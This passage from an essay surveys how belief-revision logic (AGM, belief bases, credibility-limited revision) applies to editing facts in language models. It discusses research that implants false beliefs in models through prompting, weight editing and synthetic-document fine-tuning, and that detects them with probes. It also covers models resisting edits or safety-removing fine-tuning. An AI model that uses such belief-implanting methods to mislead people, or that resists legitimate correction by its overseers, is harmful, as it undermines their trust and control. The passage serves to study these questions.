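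Later training can change this. Developers usually go on to train a model on human ratings of its answers, and raters reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this makes truth part of the standard for the model's internal states, which can then be beliefs. Because contradictory beliefs can't all be true, the model's beliefs should then also be consistent. They make a similar case for models that get information through cameras, and for models whose developers picked the training text because it was true. They acknowledge that raters reward what they think is true, which may be false. They leave this problem open and note that human perception raises a similar one. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise, so it's unclear how much of the model's internal workings the training has directed at truth.

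Hofweber and colleagues deny that an edit is a rational process, even for a model with beliefs. Someone alters the model from outside, and the model draws no conclusion from evidence. Norms about how to respond to evidence, such as Bayesian conditioning, therefore do not yet apply to models. But norms about which beliefs go together still apply to the edited model's beliefs, however it acquired them.

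The AGM postulates Closure and Consistency describe the revised beliefs alone, so an edited model can violate them. Inclusion and Vacuity compare the beliefs before and after the edit. If an edit made the model a coherent believer in a quite different world, in which Paris is in Spain, the model would not be irrational on this view, though the editor would have done a bad job. The people who want the edit are the ones who require unrelated beliefs to stay the same, so this requirement is better treated as a specification for the editing method than as a test of the model's rationality.

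### Simulators and databases

Some researchers doubt that a language model is a single believer whose beliefs can be edited. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained on text by many authors represents those authors in order to predict what each would write. On his view, only the agents that the model simulates in a given context have beliefs. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit request doesn't specify which agent's beliefs should change. If a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when it writes like an encyclopedia and in Paris when it writes like a tourist, the edit may have changed one agent's beliefs but not the other's.

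Others treat a language model as a database. A database has no aim of being consistent, and if two entries conflict, whoever maintains it is at fault. Hase and colleagues think that training on human ratings counts against both pictures, because it pushes a model toward one truthful and fairly consistent set of answers. They add that nobody knows how strong this effect is. An edited model may therefore be inconsistent because the editing method is poor, because the model can't keep its beliefs consistent, or because it is faithfully reproducing inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing the last two explanations by training a model from scratch on text whose consistency the experimenters control.

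Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, object to editing on more practical grounds. They argue that it can't be a systematic remedy for factual errors, and that promoting it encourages people to trust models for facts. The alternatives they prefer include retrieval, which separates the memory for facts from the ability to draw inferences. Retrieval gives the facts a definite location, but the model that reads the documents still has its own answers, as GPT-4o's lost knowledge of the past showed. Someone still has to say what the model should conclude from the documents and its own answers.

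### Inferring beliefs from behavior

Another way to decide what a model believes is to ask whether attributing beliefs to it helps predict what it does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman described this position, called interpretationism, in 2025. It holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned the idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

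They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For every case they used 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to order a test or take a bet. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the probability that the model says yes is

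$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$. The condition on $\beta_j$ means that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimated $z$ from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked a random pair of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. The strongest models also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on two domains and tested it on the third. The weak models were much less predictable.

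This is good evidence that a capable model has something like a degree of belief about a given question. It is weaker evidence that the model's beliefs about related facts are consistent, which fact editing needs, because all 16 prompts concern the same uncertain event. A model could pass the test while its beliefs about the Tower's city and the Tower's country contradict each other. Smolin and Wilder also tested only unedited models, and the worry is that an edit may change one answer without changing whatever produces the others.

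Smolin and Wilder also asked whose beliefs these are. They could belong to the model, meaning a set of weights, or to an instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Instances of one model still tended to agree, so some of the belief belongs to the weights. Someone who edits the weights is trying to change every instance, but a test that asks once, after one piece of reasoning, partly measures chance variation in the reasoning.

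### How high a credence must be

AGM needs beliefs that an agent either has or lacks, and a degree of belief is a number. The obvious bridge is a threshold. Hofweber and colleagues use one when they say that a model minimally assents to a sentence if the probability of a "yes" is "sufficiently high". Let $cr(p)$ be the model's credence in $p$. Then

$$\text{the model believes } p \quad \text{if and only if} \quad cr(p) \geq t$$

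for some threshold $t$, such as 0.9.

This conflicts with Closure. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of twenty independent facts and therefore believes each one. Closure requires it to believe their conjunction too, but its credence in the conjunction is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, far below the threshold. With 45 such facts, the credence in the conjunction drops to about 0.099, so the credence that at least one is false is just over 0.9. The model then believes each of the 45 facts and also believes that at least one of them is false, so its beliefs are contradictory even though its credences are coherent.

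Raising the threshold to 1 avoids the problem, but then the model believes almost nothing. A more sensible response is to require closure only for short arguments. If a conclusion follows from premises $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then coherent credences satisfy

$$cr(\text{conclusion}) \geq 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - cr(p_i)\bigr)$$

whether or not the premises are independent. With credences of 0.95 in "The Tower is in Rome" and "Rome is in Italy", the credence that the Tower is in Italy must be at least 0.90. A tester with a threshold of 0.9 can therefore insist on Italy. After a third premise at 0.95 the guarantee falls to 0.85, and a model that declines to commit itself may be reasoning correctly. Before marking down an edited model on a question that takes several steps, the tester should check how confident the model is of each step.

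### Where a credence shows

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one), and these are not yet credences in sentences. Hofweber and colleagues propose a conversion. Ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, such as "yes" or "sure". Call this sum $as(p)$, and let $ds(p)$ be the corresponding sum for "no" and its equivalents. The credence is

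$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and denial leaves out evasive replies. If an edited model gives a total probability of 0.60 to assenting that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, 0.15 to denying it and 0.25 to changing the subject, its credence is $0.60/0.75 = 0.8$. The formula measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

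The formula doesn't require the credences in $p$ and $\neg p$ to add up to 1, because the two come from separate questions. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.8 that the Tower is in Rome and 0.6 that it is not. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce to show why such incoherence is a defect in anything that aims at truth. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the squares, so lower scores are better. The model scores 0.40 if the Tower is in Rome and 0.80 if it isn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have scored 0.32 and 0.72, which is more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the truth is.

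Models can express confidence in words as well as in probabilities, and an edit can get either one wrong. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about an album, but it also applies to the Tower. A model might show 80 percent confidence by giving the answer "Rome" a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to the sentence "Rome, I am 80% sure of it." If an editor raises the probability of "Rome" to 0.95 to make the model 95 percent confident, the model may still follow the answer with any expression of doubt. Training the model always to produce the longer sentence also pushes the probability of "Rome" itself to 1, so a tester who looks only at that number will conclude that the model is certain.

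Hase and colleagues see no general way to choose between a model's token probabilities and the probabilities it states. Training on human ratings encourages models to express uncertainty in words, or to avoid expressing it, and has made token probabilities less reliable on some benchmarks. Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen the case for asking the model for a probability. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the available responses together. In weak models it was much less predictive. But Smolin and Wilder didn't compare stated probabilities with token probabilities, and an edit that trains the model to complete one sentence might change either one without changing the other.

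A tester can also look at decisions. Smolin and Wilder wrote groups of prompts that should lead to the same choice. For example, a model should take a bet that wins two points or loses one when the probability of winning is above a third, and it should make the same choice when the prompt sets the threshold at a third directly. Weaker models often required a higher probability to take the bet, while the strongest models treated the versions nearly alike. A tester could similarly ask an edited model to book a trip to the Tower or bet on which country it is in. An edit that changes only the wording of an answer would probably not change these decisions.

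### Explicit and derived beliefs

We must also decide how to represent the sentences the model believes. A belief set that contains "The Tower is in Paris" also contains everything that follows from it, with the same status. *Deductive belief change* criticizes belief sets because they do not separate explicit beliefs from merely derived ones, are computationally intractable, and can't distinguish one inconsistent state from another. The last problem matters for edited models, which may well believe both that the Tower is in Paris and that it is in Rome. All contradictory belief sets are identical because each contains every sentence. A finite belief base can contain both locations and still differ from one that contains contradictory claims about the prime minister.

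The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed the theory of changing bases directly. Hansson (1992), in *In defense of base contraction*, argued that bases can account for repeated changes of belief that the theory of closed sets had not satisfactorily explained. Base contraction gives up a sentence $p$ as follows. Take the base $B$ and find its remainders, the largest subsets that do not imply $p$. Write $B \bot p$ for the set of all of them. Let a selection function $\gamma$ pick the best ones, and keep the sentences that these have in common:

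$$B \div p = \bigcap \gamma(B \bot p)$$

The agent then believes whatever follows from the remaining base. AGM's own construction, partial meet contraction, has the same form but starts from the closed set $K$. With a base, by contrast, a derived belief is kept only if what remains in the base still implies it.

Suppose an agent must stop believing that the Tower is in Paris. If it believed "The Tower is in France" only because that follows from "The Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France", it drops that belief too. If it also held the belief explicitly, perhaps from a book about French monuments, the agent keeps it. The same difference affects what happens when the agent revises by "The Tower is in Rome", with ordinary geography again built into the logic.

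| | "The Tower is in France" is only derived | "The Tower is in France" is also explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Tower in Paris; Paris in France; Rome in Italy | The same three sentences and Tower in France |
| After giving up "The Tower is in Paris" | No view on the Tower's country | The Tower is in France |
| Largest parts of the base that allow the Tower to be in Rome | One: Paris in France, Rome in Italy | Two: Paris in France with Rome in Italy, or Paris in France with Tower in France |
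| After revising by "The Tower is in Rome" | The Tower is in Italy | Depends on which part the agent prefers |

Both agents start with the same belief set, so a theory based only on that set can't explain why they should end up with different beliefs. The agent with three sentences also needs no ranking of its beliefs to conclude that the Tower is in Italy, because the only conflicting belief disappears along with its support.

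Full meet revision, the crudest method, is also tolerable when applied to bases. It keeps only the sentences that all the remainders share, which in the four-sentence base is just "Paris is in France". But it loses "Rome is in Italy", which the agent had no good reason to doubt, so the agent cannot tell which country the Tower is in.

The drawback is that the outcome depends on how the base divides its content into sentences. An agent whose base contains the single sentence "The Tower is in Paris and opened in 1889" loses the opening date when it gives up the location, while an agent with two separate sentences keeps the date. For a person, the division may reflect how they came to believe the two things, but for a neural network there may be no fact about how its content divides into sentences.

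### The recovery postulate

The sharpest disagreement between the two theories concerns what happens when an agent gives up a belief and then gets it back. AGM's postulates for contraction include Recovery:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

Under the recovery postulate, removing $p$ and then adding it again restores all your original beliefs. The postulate is meant to prevent needless losses of belief, and it sounds harmless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds it seems to be back where she started.

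In its own counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although the only source for that was the novel.

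Closed sets have this effect because they contain many conditionals that nobody has thought of. If an agent believes $q$, its belief set also contains "if $p$, then $q$" for any $p$. Suppose the agent gives up $p$ and some remainder $R$ lacks this conditional. $R$ is as large as it can be without implying $p$, so adding the conditional would make it imply $p$. Then $R$ alone must imply "if ($p$ implies $q$), then $p$", which in classical logic is equivalent to $p$. But $R$ does not imply $p$, so every remainder must contain the conditional, and the agent regains $q$ when it regains $p$.

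A base contains such a conditional only if the agent put it there. Suppose an agent with the three-sentence base gives up "The Tower is in France" by dropping "The Tower is in Paris", then hears that the Tower is in France after all. With a base, the agent believes that the Tower is somewhere in France. With a closed set and Recovery, it concludes that the Tower is in Paris, although nobody has told it so since it dropped that belief. The base clearly gives the right result here. Recovery can still hold for a base in some cases. An agent that gives up "The Tower is in Paris" and later gets it back can again derive that the Tower is in France, because it never stopped believing that Paris is in France.

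Replacing Recovery has proved difficult for belief sets. One candidate is Core-retainment, which allows an agent to drop a belief only if that belief somehow helped to imply the one it had to give up. On closed sets, however, Core-retainment implies Recovery. Another construction, severe withdrawal, avoids Recovery but has the absurd consequence that, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them requires giving up the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* would be unable to give up the first belief without the second, or the second without the first. Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement has won wide acceptance.

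On a base, Core-retainment works as its inventors intended. "Rome is in Italy" plays no part in implying that the Tower is in Paris, so an agent who gives up the belief about the Tower must keep the one about Rome. An editor could use this form of locality for requests to make a model forget something. Core-retainment also gives the editor a reason not to expect a model that has forgotten where the Tower is to remember Paris after learning only that the Tower is in France.

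### Which picture fits a network

A language model has probably learned many conclusions separately from their premises. Its training text contains both "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France", and training on next-word prediction rewards memorizing both. The four-sentence base is therefore more likely to describe the model's beliefs about a famous landmark. If the training text mentions only the town of an obscure chapel, the model would have to infer the country when asked. An edit to the chapel's town should then carry over to its country more easily than an edit to the Tower's city.

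This would help to explain why edited models fail so often on facts that follow from the edit, but it doesn't excuse all the failures it explains. If an editor removes "The Tower is in Paris" without replacing it, a model that separately stores the Tower's country as France may reasonably keep that belief. If the editor replaces Paris with Rome, the model can't keep it without giving up the belief that Rome is in Italy.

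Storing a sentence separately doesn't give it separate support. A guidebook writer may have written that the Eiffel Tower is in France only because it is in Paris. If a network memorizes that sentence and an editor then removes its belief that the Tower is in Paris, the explicit belief that the Tower is in France loses its only justification. Doyle's truth maintenance systems recorded such reasons, but ordinary training doesn't keep them in any form that an editor can look up. The belief base used to judge an edit should therefore contain the sentences for which there is independent evidence, and someone has to decide which those are. Reading a base off the network's weights, even if that became possible, would show only which sentences the network stores.

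Some systems do have an explicit belief base. Mitchell and colleagues keep edits in a memory outside the model, where anyone can read the list, remove an entry and know exactly what they have removed. But this base contains only the edits. The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in France remains in the weights, and the system has to detect that a question about the Tower's country falls under an edit about its city.

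In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) added a store of sentences to a question-answering model without changing the model's weights. Each sentence has a true or false label and a score for how strongly the system believes it, such as 0.9 for "a poodle is a dog". The researchers also supplied 2,612 constraints, for example that a dog has a tail and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. After each batch of questions, a constraint solver searched for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty, with penalties for contradicting the model's answers and for violating constraints. The model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver labeled "vertebrate" false, because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with the pine being a tree.

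Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants. By the end, the model's unaided answers satisfied 72.5 percent of the constraints that applied to them, compared with 96.0 percent with the solver. Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 85.8 on F1, a score that penalizes both missed truths and accepted falsehoods. Reminding the model of relevant stored beliefs before each question brought a small further gain. In a separate test close to fact editing, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs in the store, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections, so the changes spread to other beliefs.

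The solver also introduced errors while making the beliefs consistent. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also believed that rats catch mice and have tails, and enough weak evidence like this outweighed the correct answer, so the system concluded that a rat is a cat. The same could happen to an edit. If "The Tower is in Rome" entered the store as one more weighted belief, the solver might reject it because of the model's beliefs about France, the world's fair of 1889 and other things connected with Paris. To satisfy the Success postulate, an editor would have to prevent the solver from overturning the edit. Kassner and colleagues also wrote the constraints in advance for a small domain, which nobody could do for everything a language model can discuss.

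### What coherence costs

Even a perfect list of explicit beliefs leaves their consequences to be worked out. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete. No known method for such problems avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. With 100 independent yes-or-no facts, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations to consider. A finite base makes the input manageable, but checking it for consistency can still be this hard.

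Hase and colleagues add that an agent has other things to do besides tracing every implication of what it learns. Someone who makes a puzzling observation thinks about it for a while and then moves on. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and it is usually rational. A travel agent, human or artificial, who learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome needs to stop selling Paris tours of it, but working out what the move means for the history of French engineering would waste the customer's time.

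If a belief set is a set of commitments, as Levi reads it, the edited model can draw the consequences of the new fact when it needs them to answer a question. An editor can use computation in advance, by training the model on many consequences, or later, by letting it reason before each answer. Hase and colleagues complain that comparisons of editing methods do not control for computation at all. If a method gets more downstream facts right by using a hundred times the computation, whether it is an improvement depends on how many edits there are and what the model is for.

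Limited resources excuse some failures better than others. If a model has not worked out who would now own the Tower and answers that it doesn't know, it has saved some computation. But answering "France" when asked for the Tower's country, just after placing the Tower in Rome, saves almost none, because the model already has both premises and needs only one more step. If a system acts on its answers, the harm from that mistake could easily outweigh the computation saved.

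## Deciding whether the request should be believed

The Success postulate requires an agent to believe the new sentence after revising, and efficacy measures whether an edited model meets the same standard. An agent that hears that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and concludes that the speaker is wrong fails this standard. In *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, Booth, Fermé and colleagues point out that an agent may have reason to reject new information, for instance because it is too implausible. Logicians use the term "non-prioritized" for revision methods that permit such rejection, because the new sentence does not automatically take priority over the old beliefs.

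A model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and 324 meters tall might be asked to change the height to 330 meters. This is plausible because a new antenna could explain the difference, as one did in 2022. AGM revision accepts this request, but it also accepts a request to change the location to Rome.

### Theories that let an agent refuse

David Makinson, one of AGM's three founders, proposed screened revision in 1997. The agent treats some of its beliefs as a protected core. If the new sentence is consistent with the core, the agent revises its beliefs to include it and keeps every core belief. Otherwise it changes nothing. A model with "The Tower is in Paris" in its core accepts the new height and ignores the request about Rome.

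Suppose instead that the core contains only "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy". The Rome request is consistent with these, so the model accepts it, and because it must keep "Rome is in Italy", it has to conclude that the Tower is in Italy. The AGM postulates alone would have let it keep believing that the Tower is in France and stop believing that Rome is in Italy. Screened revision can therefore help even with requests that the model should accept, if the editor puts the facts that no edit should change into the core. However, if a core belief is mistaken, no request can correct it.

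Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson developed selective revision in the late 1990s for cases where an agent should accept only part of what it hears. In their example, a child reports that a dinosaur has broken grandmother's vase, and the parent believes only that the vase is broken. Formally, a function $f$ picks out the acceptable part of the request, normally something that follows from it, and the agent revises by that part:

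$$K \circ p = K * f(p)$$

Selective revision, in which a model accepts only part of the new information, suits news articles better than the usual edit requests. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall and stands in Rome" can accept the height and reject the city. But the bare triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) has hardly any part worth accepting. It implies that the Tower is in Paris or in Rome, which the model already believes.

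Credibility-limited revision is all or nothing. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility limited revision*, describe five ways of constructing non-prioritized operators. The basic idea is to start with an ordinary AGM revision $*$ and a set $C$ of credible sentences:

$$K \circ p = \begin{cases} K * p & \text{if } p \in C \\ K & \text{if } p \notin C \end{cases}$$

*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) adds a middle level of credibility. If a sentence is fairly credible but not credible enough to believe, the agent gives up its belief that the sentence is false but does not come to believe the sentence. A model that puts the Rome request at this level would no longer be sure that the Tower is in Paris.

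| Theory | "The Tower is 330 meters tall" | "The Tower is in Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Screened revision, with "The Tower is in Paris" in the core | Accepts it | Changes nothing |
| Selective revision | Accepts it | Accepts at most a weaker claim that fits its old beliefs |
| Credibility-limited revision, with Rome outside the credible set | Accepts it | Changes nothing |
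| Two-level version, with Rome at the middle level | Accepts it | Becomes unsure where the Tower is |

A request to forget something raises the same question, because the model may have good reason to keep the belief. Garapa credits Fermé and Hansson with the corresponding operation, shielded contraction, which lets an agent keep a belief it was asked to give up. A similar limit could fix update, which allows impossible changes such as a dead person coming back to life. If the agent can move from each possible world only to worlds it considers reachable, a request for an impossible change fails.

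### Conditions on the credible set

The definition works with any set $C$, including silly ones, so the theory needs conditions on it. These are the main ones:

- No contradiction is credible.
- If $p$ is credible, so is everything that follows from $p$.
- If "$p$ or $q$" is credible, then at least one of $p$ and $q$ is.
- Every sentence consistent with the agent's current beliefs is credible.
- If $p$ is credible, so is everything the agent would believe after revising by $p$.

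All five hold if the agent chooses a set of credible worlds that includes every world it now considers possible, ranks those worlds ahead of all others, and counts a sentence as credible when it is true in at least one of them.

An editor can test some of these conditions. For example, a model that would accept "The Tower is in Rome" must also accept "The Tower is in Italy" if someone requests that instead. Other conditions are doubtful for a language model. If every sentence consistent with the old beliefs is credible, the model can refuse only claims that contradict its beliefs. A model whose training text ends in 2024 has few beliefs about 2026, so it would have to believe almost any consistent rumor about that year.

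The condition on "or" sentences conflicts with a natural way of choosing $C$, which is to set a minimum probability. Suppose a sentence counts as credible if the model gave it a credence of at least 1 percent before the request. If the model gave 0.6 percent each to the Tower being in Rome and being in Milan, then "The Tower is in Rome or in Milan" has a credence of 1.2 percent and is credible. Neither half is credible, which breaks the condition.

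In place of Success, credibility-limited revision satisfies a weaker postulate called relative success:

$$p \in K \circ p \quad \text{or} \quad K \circ p = K$$

The agent either believes the new sentence or changes nothing at all. An edit that fails to move the Tower to Rome but makes the model forget when it opened violates relative success, and so does an edit that leaves the model wavering between Paris and Rome. A low efficacy score can't tell the editor whether the model stayed as it was or ended up in one of these damaged states. (Garapa's middle level violates relative success on purpose, since an agent there gives up a belief and gets no new one.)

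Anyone who applies these theories needs a way to determine the credible set. Almeida and Casals complain that AGM theory gives little guidance on how to get an agent's preferences from users or data, and the same is true of the core, the function $f$ and the set $C$. Membership in the credible set also doesn't depend on the source. "The Tower is in Rome" is either in $C$ or not, whether it comes from the city of Paris or from an anonymous user. An editor could give each source its own credible set, or follow Bayesians and give each report a numerical weight.

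### Corrections from operators and claims from users

An AI system is corrigible if people can change its behavior even when it has an incentive not to change. Hase and colleagues extend this to beliefs, so that a completely corrigible model would accept any edit. They argue that if everyone trusted a new belief, we would want a model to adopt it no matter how badly it conflicted with the model's other beliefs. They also want to test editing methods on the beliefs that are hardest to overturn.

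Nobody knows how to grade a test that uses an edit as implausible as "the moon is made of cheese." It's hard to imagine any plausible world in which the edit is true, so there is no standard for the downstream facts, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Hase and colleagues add that we might reasonably not require any revision process to handle a request like "2 + 2 = 5."

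Hase and colleagues also want models to resist some requests, because users of public chatbots will try to get them to accept falsehoods. They cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and co-authors in which people could talk chatbots into some false claims but not others. Existing evaluations of editing do not separate requests that a model should accept from those it should reject.

One proposal divides the cases by channel. Changes to the weights would fall under Success, because they come from the operator, and claims in conversation would fall under something like credibility-limited revision, because they can come from anyone. A good argument for this is that few people can change a deployed model's weights, and those people are accountable for the results. The model can also weigh and doubt a claim made in conversation, but it cannot consider a weight edit before the edit takes effect. If Hofweber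 and colleagues are right that an edit is not a rational process, Success is a specification for the editor's tool.

Someone who can edit a model's weights may have no authority to do so, since anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it. Hase and colleagues would like models to resist fine-tuning that removes safety training or recovers undesirable knowledge, either by making such an edit difficult, perhaps with a mechanism that ruins the model if someone tries, or by having the model express doubts about its own statements. Legitimate corrections also arrive as text, since an operator can put them into the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) or let the model search the news. Whether to believe a request should depend on who is making it and whether anyone has verified that. Whether it comes through the weights or as text is only a rough indication of this,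 though it may be the best default available.

### Four grades of plausibility, three ways to implant a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how far models accept false facts, and their experiments show which requests models resist. They wanted to know whether an implanted fact behaves like one that the model learned in ordinary training, a property they call belief depth. They wrote 24 facts in four grades of plausibility:

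| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Assad's regime in December 2024 failed |
| Before the cutoff: recent events, false but conceivable | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle: technical falsehoods that sound right | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
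| Egregious: conflicts with basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs for each fact, describing a world where it is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. They chose this format, which is much more detailed than a triple, partly to settle questions that a bare request leaves open, such as whether the length of the year stays the same if gravity changes.

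They implanted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using three methods for each. For prompting, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts, as convincing as it could make them, and the researchers used the best one. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method built on MEMIT and designed to confine each change to directions in the weights that other knowledge doesn't use. In the third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per fact to generate.

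### What the implanted facts did to the models

The tests of generality measure whether a model applies a fact in tasks that don't require stating it. For example, a model that has learned the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F has to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in bakery kitchens, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

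Prompting and document fine-tuning both did well on these tests except on egregious facts. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help. These tests may understate how well AlphaEdit works, because it links one subject to one object and the researchers had to split each story into single sentences to use it. It might do better with a simple request, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

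In the robustness tests, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, or had Claude argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, apart from some of the egregious facts. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, on six of the facts with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and it changed sides partway through its reasoning in 10 percent of cases or fewer.

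A model that responds rationally to evidence should sometimes give up an implanted belief when challenged, so a high robustness score isn't always a good sign. In a sample debate about Kansas, Claude argued mainly that a 52–48 vote was too narrow to change the law so quickly, though voters had actually rejected the amendment with 59 percent against. Claude's argument was weak, and a model that believed the vote was 52–48 had good reason to keep its belief. But when the researchers confronted models with outside facts that contradicted the implanted one, the models often kept their belief and replied that the matter needed a nuanced understanding.

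Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated topics. After prompting or document fine-tuning, the probe generally classified the implanted facts as true and the real ones as false, except when the implanted facts were the most egregious. A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained new probes to tell the implanted falsehoods from the truths and tested them on topics left out of the training. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, since the probe may detect something else about synthetic text, such as its frequent use of words that express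 surprise.

The plausibility of a fact to the unedited model was a good predictor of how well the implant would work. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions predicted most of the belief measures with an $r^2$ near 0.6. Asking the model to rate the fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well. This gives some support for using token probabilities to measure credence, at least for this purpose.

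### Content counts for more than source

These results look a little like credibility-limited revision, with the egregious facts near or beyond the edge of the credible set. But the source of a claim affected the models much less than it would affect a careful agent.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models believed the fact just as much in each case. They then put a notice at the top of every document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in egregious facts and had little or no effect on the others. The models could easily recognize the documents as false when asked, so either they did not use this ability during training or it did not stop them from absorbing the content.

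In another experiment, the models trained on conversations whose system prompt labeled the facts false and told the model to act as if they were true. This instruction to pretend prevented belief much better than a warning did, and the models no longer expressed the belief without the prompt. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this training changes how a model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Such training comes close to treating the edit request as a supposition, which the model drops when the prompt is absent.

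Evidence in the conversation had a large effect, which makes it harder to divide the norms by channel. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, models trained on the false documents expressed the false belief much less often. But a search result that supported the falsehood shifted the unedited model toward it by about as much. Search results had the strongest effect, followed by users' statements and then system prompts. If an unknown web page influences a model more than its operator's instructions do, the model's behavior reverses the proposal's priorities. A weight edit doesn't reliably determine what the model says either, since one search can undo much of the edit's effect.

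### Whether resistance to absurd facts is a failure

Document training left the models' belief in the egregious facts brittle. When models read full accounts of the false version and the true one and had to choose, they did not reliably choose the false version they had been trained on. An editor who wanted them to believe the false version has therefore failed. A defender of credibility limits could reply that the models responded sensibly, because they had overwhelming reason to think the documents were wrong, and an agent that believed anything repeated often enough would be easy to corrupt.

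The evidence supports only part of this reply, because the models did not refuse the request. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Relative success rules out this partial acceptance, since a model that declines a request should keep using the inverse square law everywhere.

The limit also depends on the amount and variety of text. Belief in the more plausible false facts was already high after 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious ones kept rising with more. One egregious false fact was that programmers widely use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. Belief in it was 80 percent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 percent after the same amount of training on 2,000 of them, repeated. A rational agent should take a strange claim more seriously when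 thousands of independent sources report it. But these documents were not independent, since a language model wrote them all from one description, and a rational agent who knew this would have treated them as little more than one report.

Whether brittleness counts against an editing method therefore depends on the request, and requests in the egregious grade differ greatly. One claims that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. No agent could fit that into a coherent set of beliefs, so it doesn't count against the method if the model rejects it. Another is the claim about cake temperature, which a person could easily believe after reading a few bad cookbooks. If a trusted operator had a good reason to make that edit and the model abandoned the new belief under mild questioning, the edit failed.

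## Choosing which old beliefs give way

If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, consistency requires removing "The Tower is in Paris" and at least one of "The Tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy". Each of the last two is compatible with the edit by itself, so logic alone doesn't determine which to remove.

### Maximal consistent subsets

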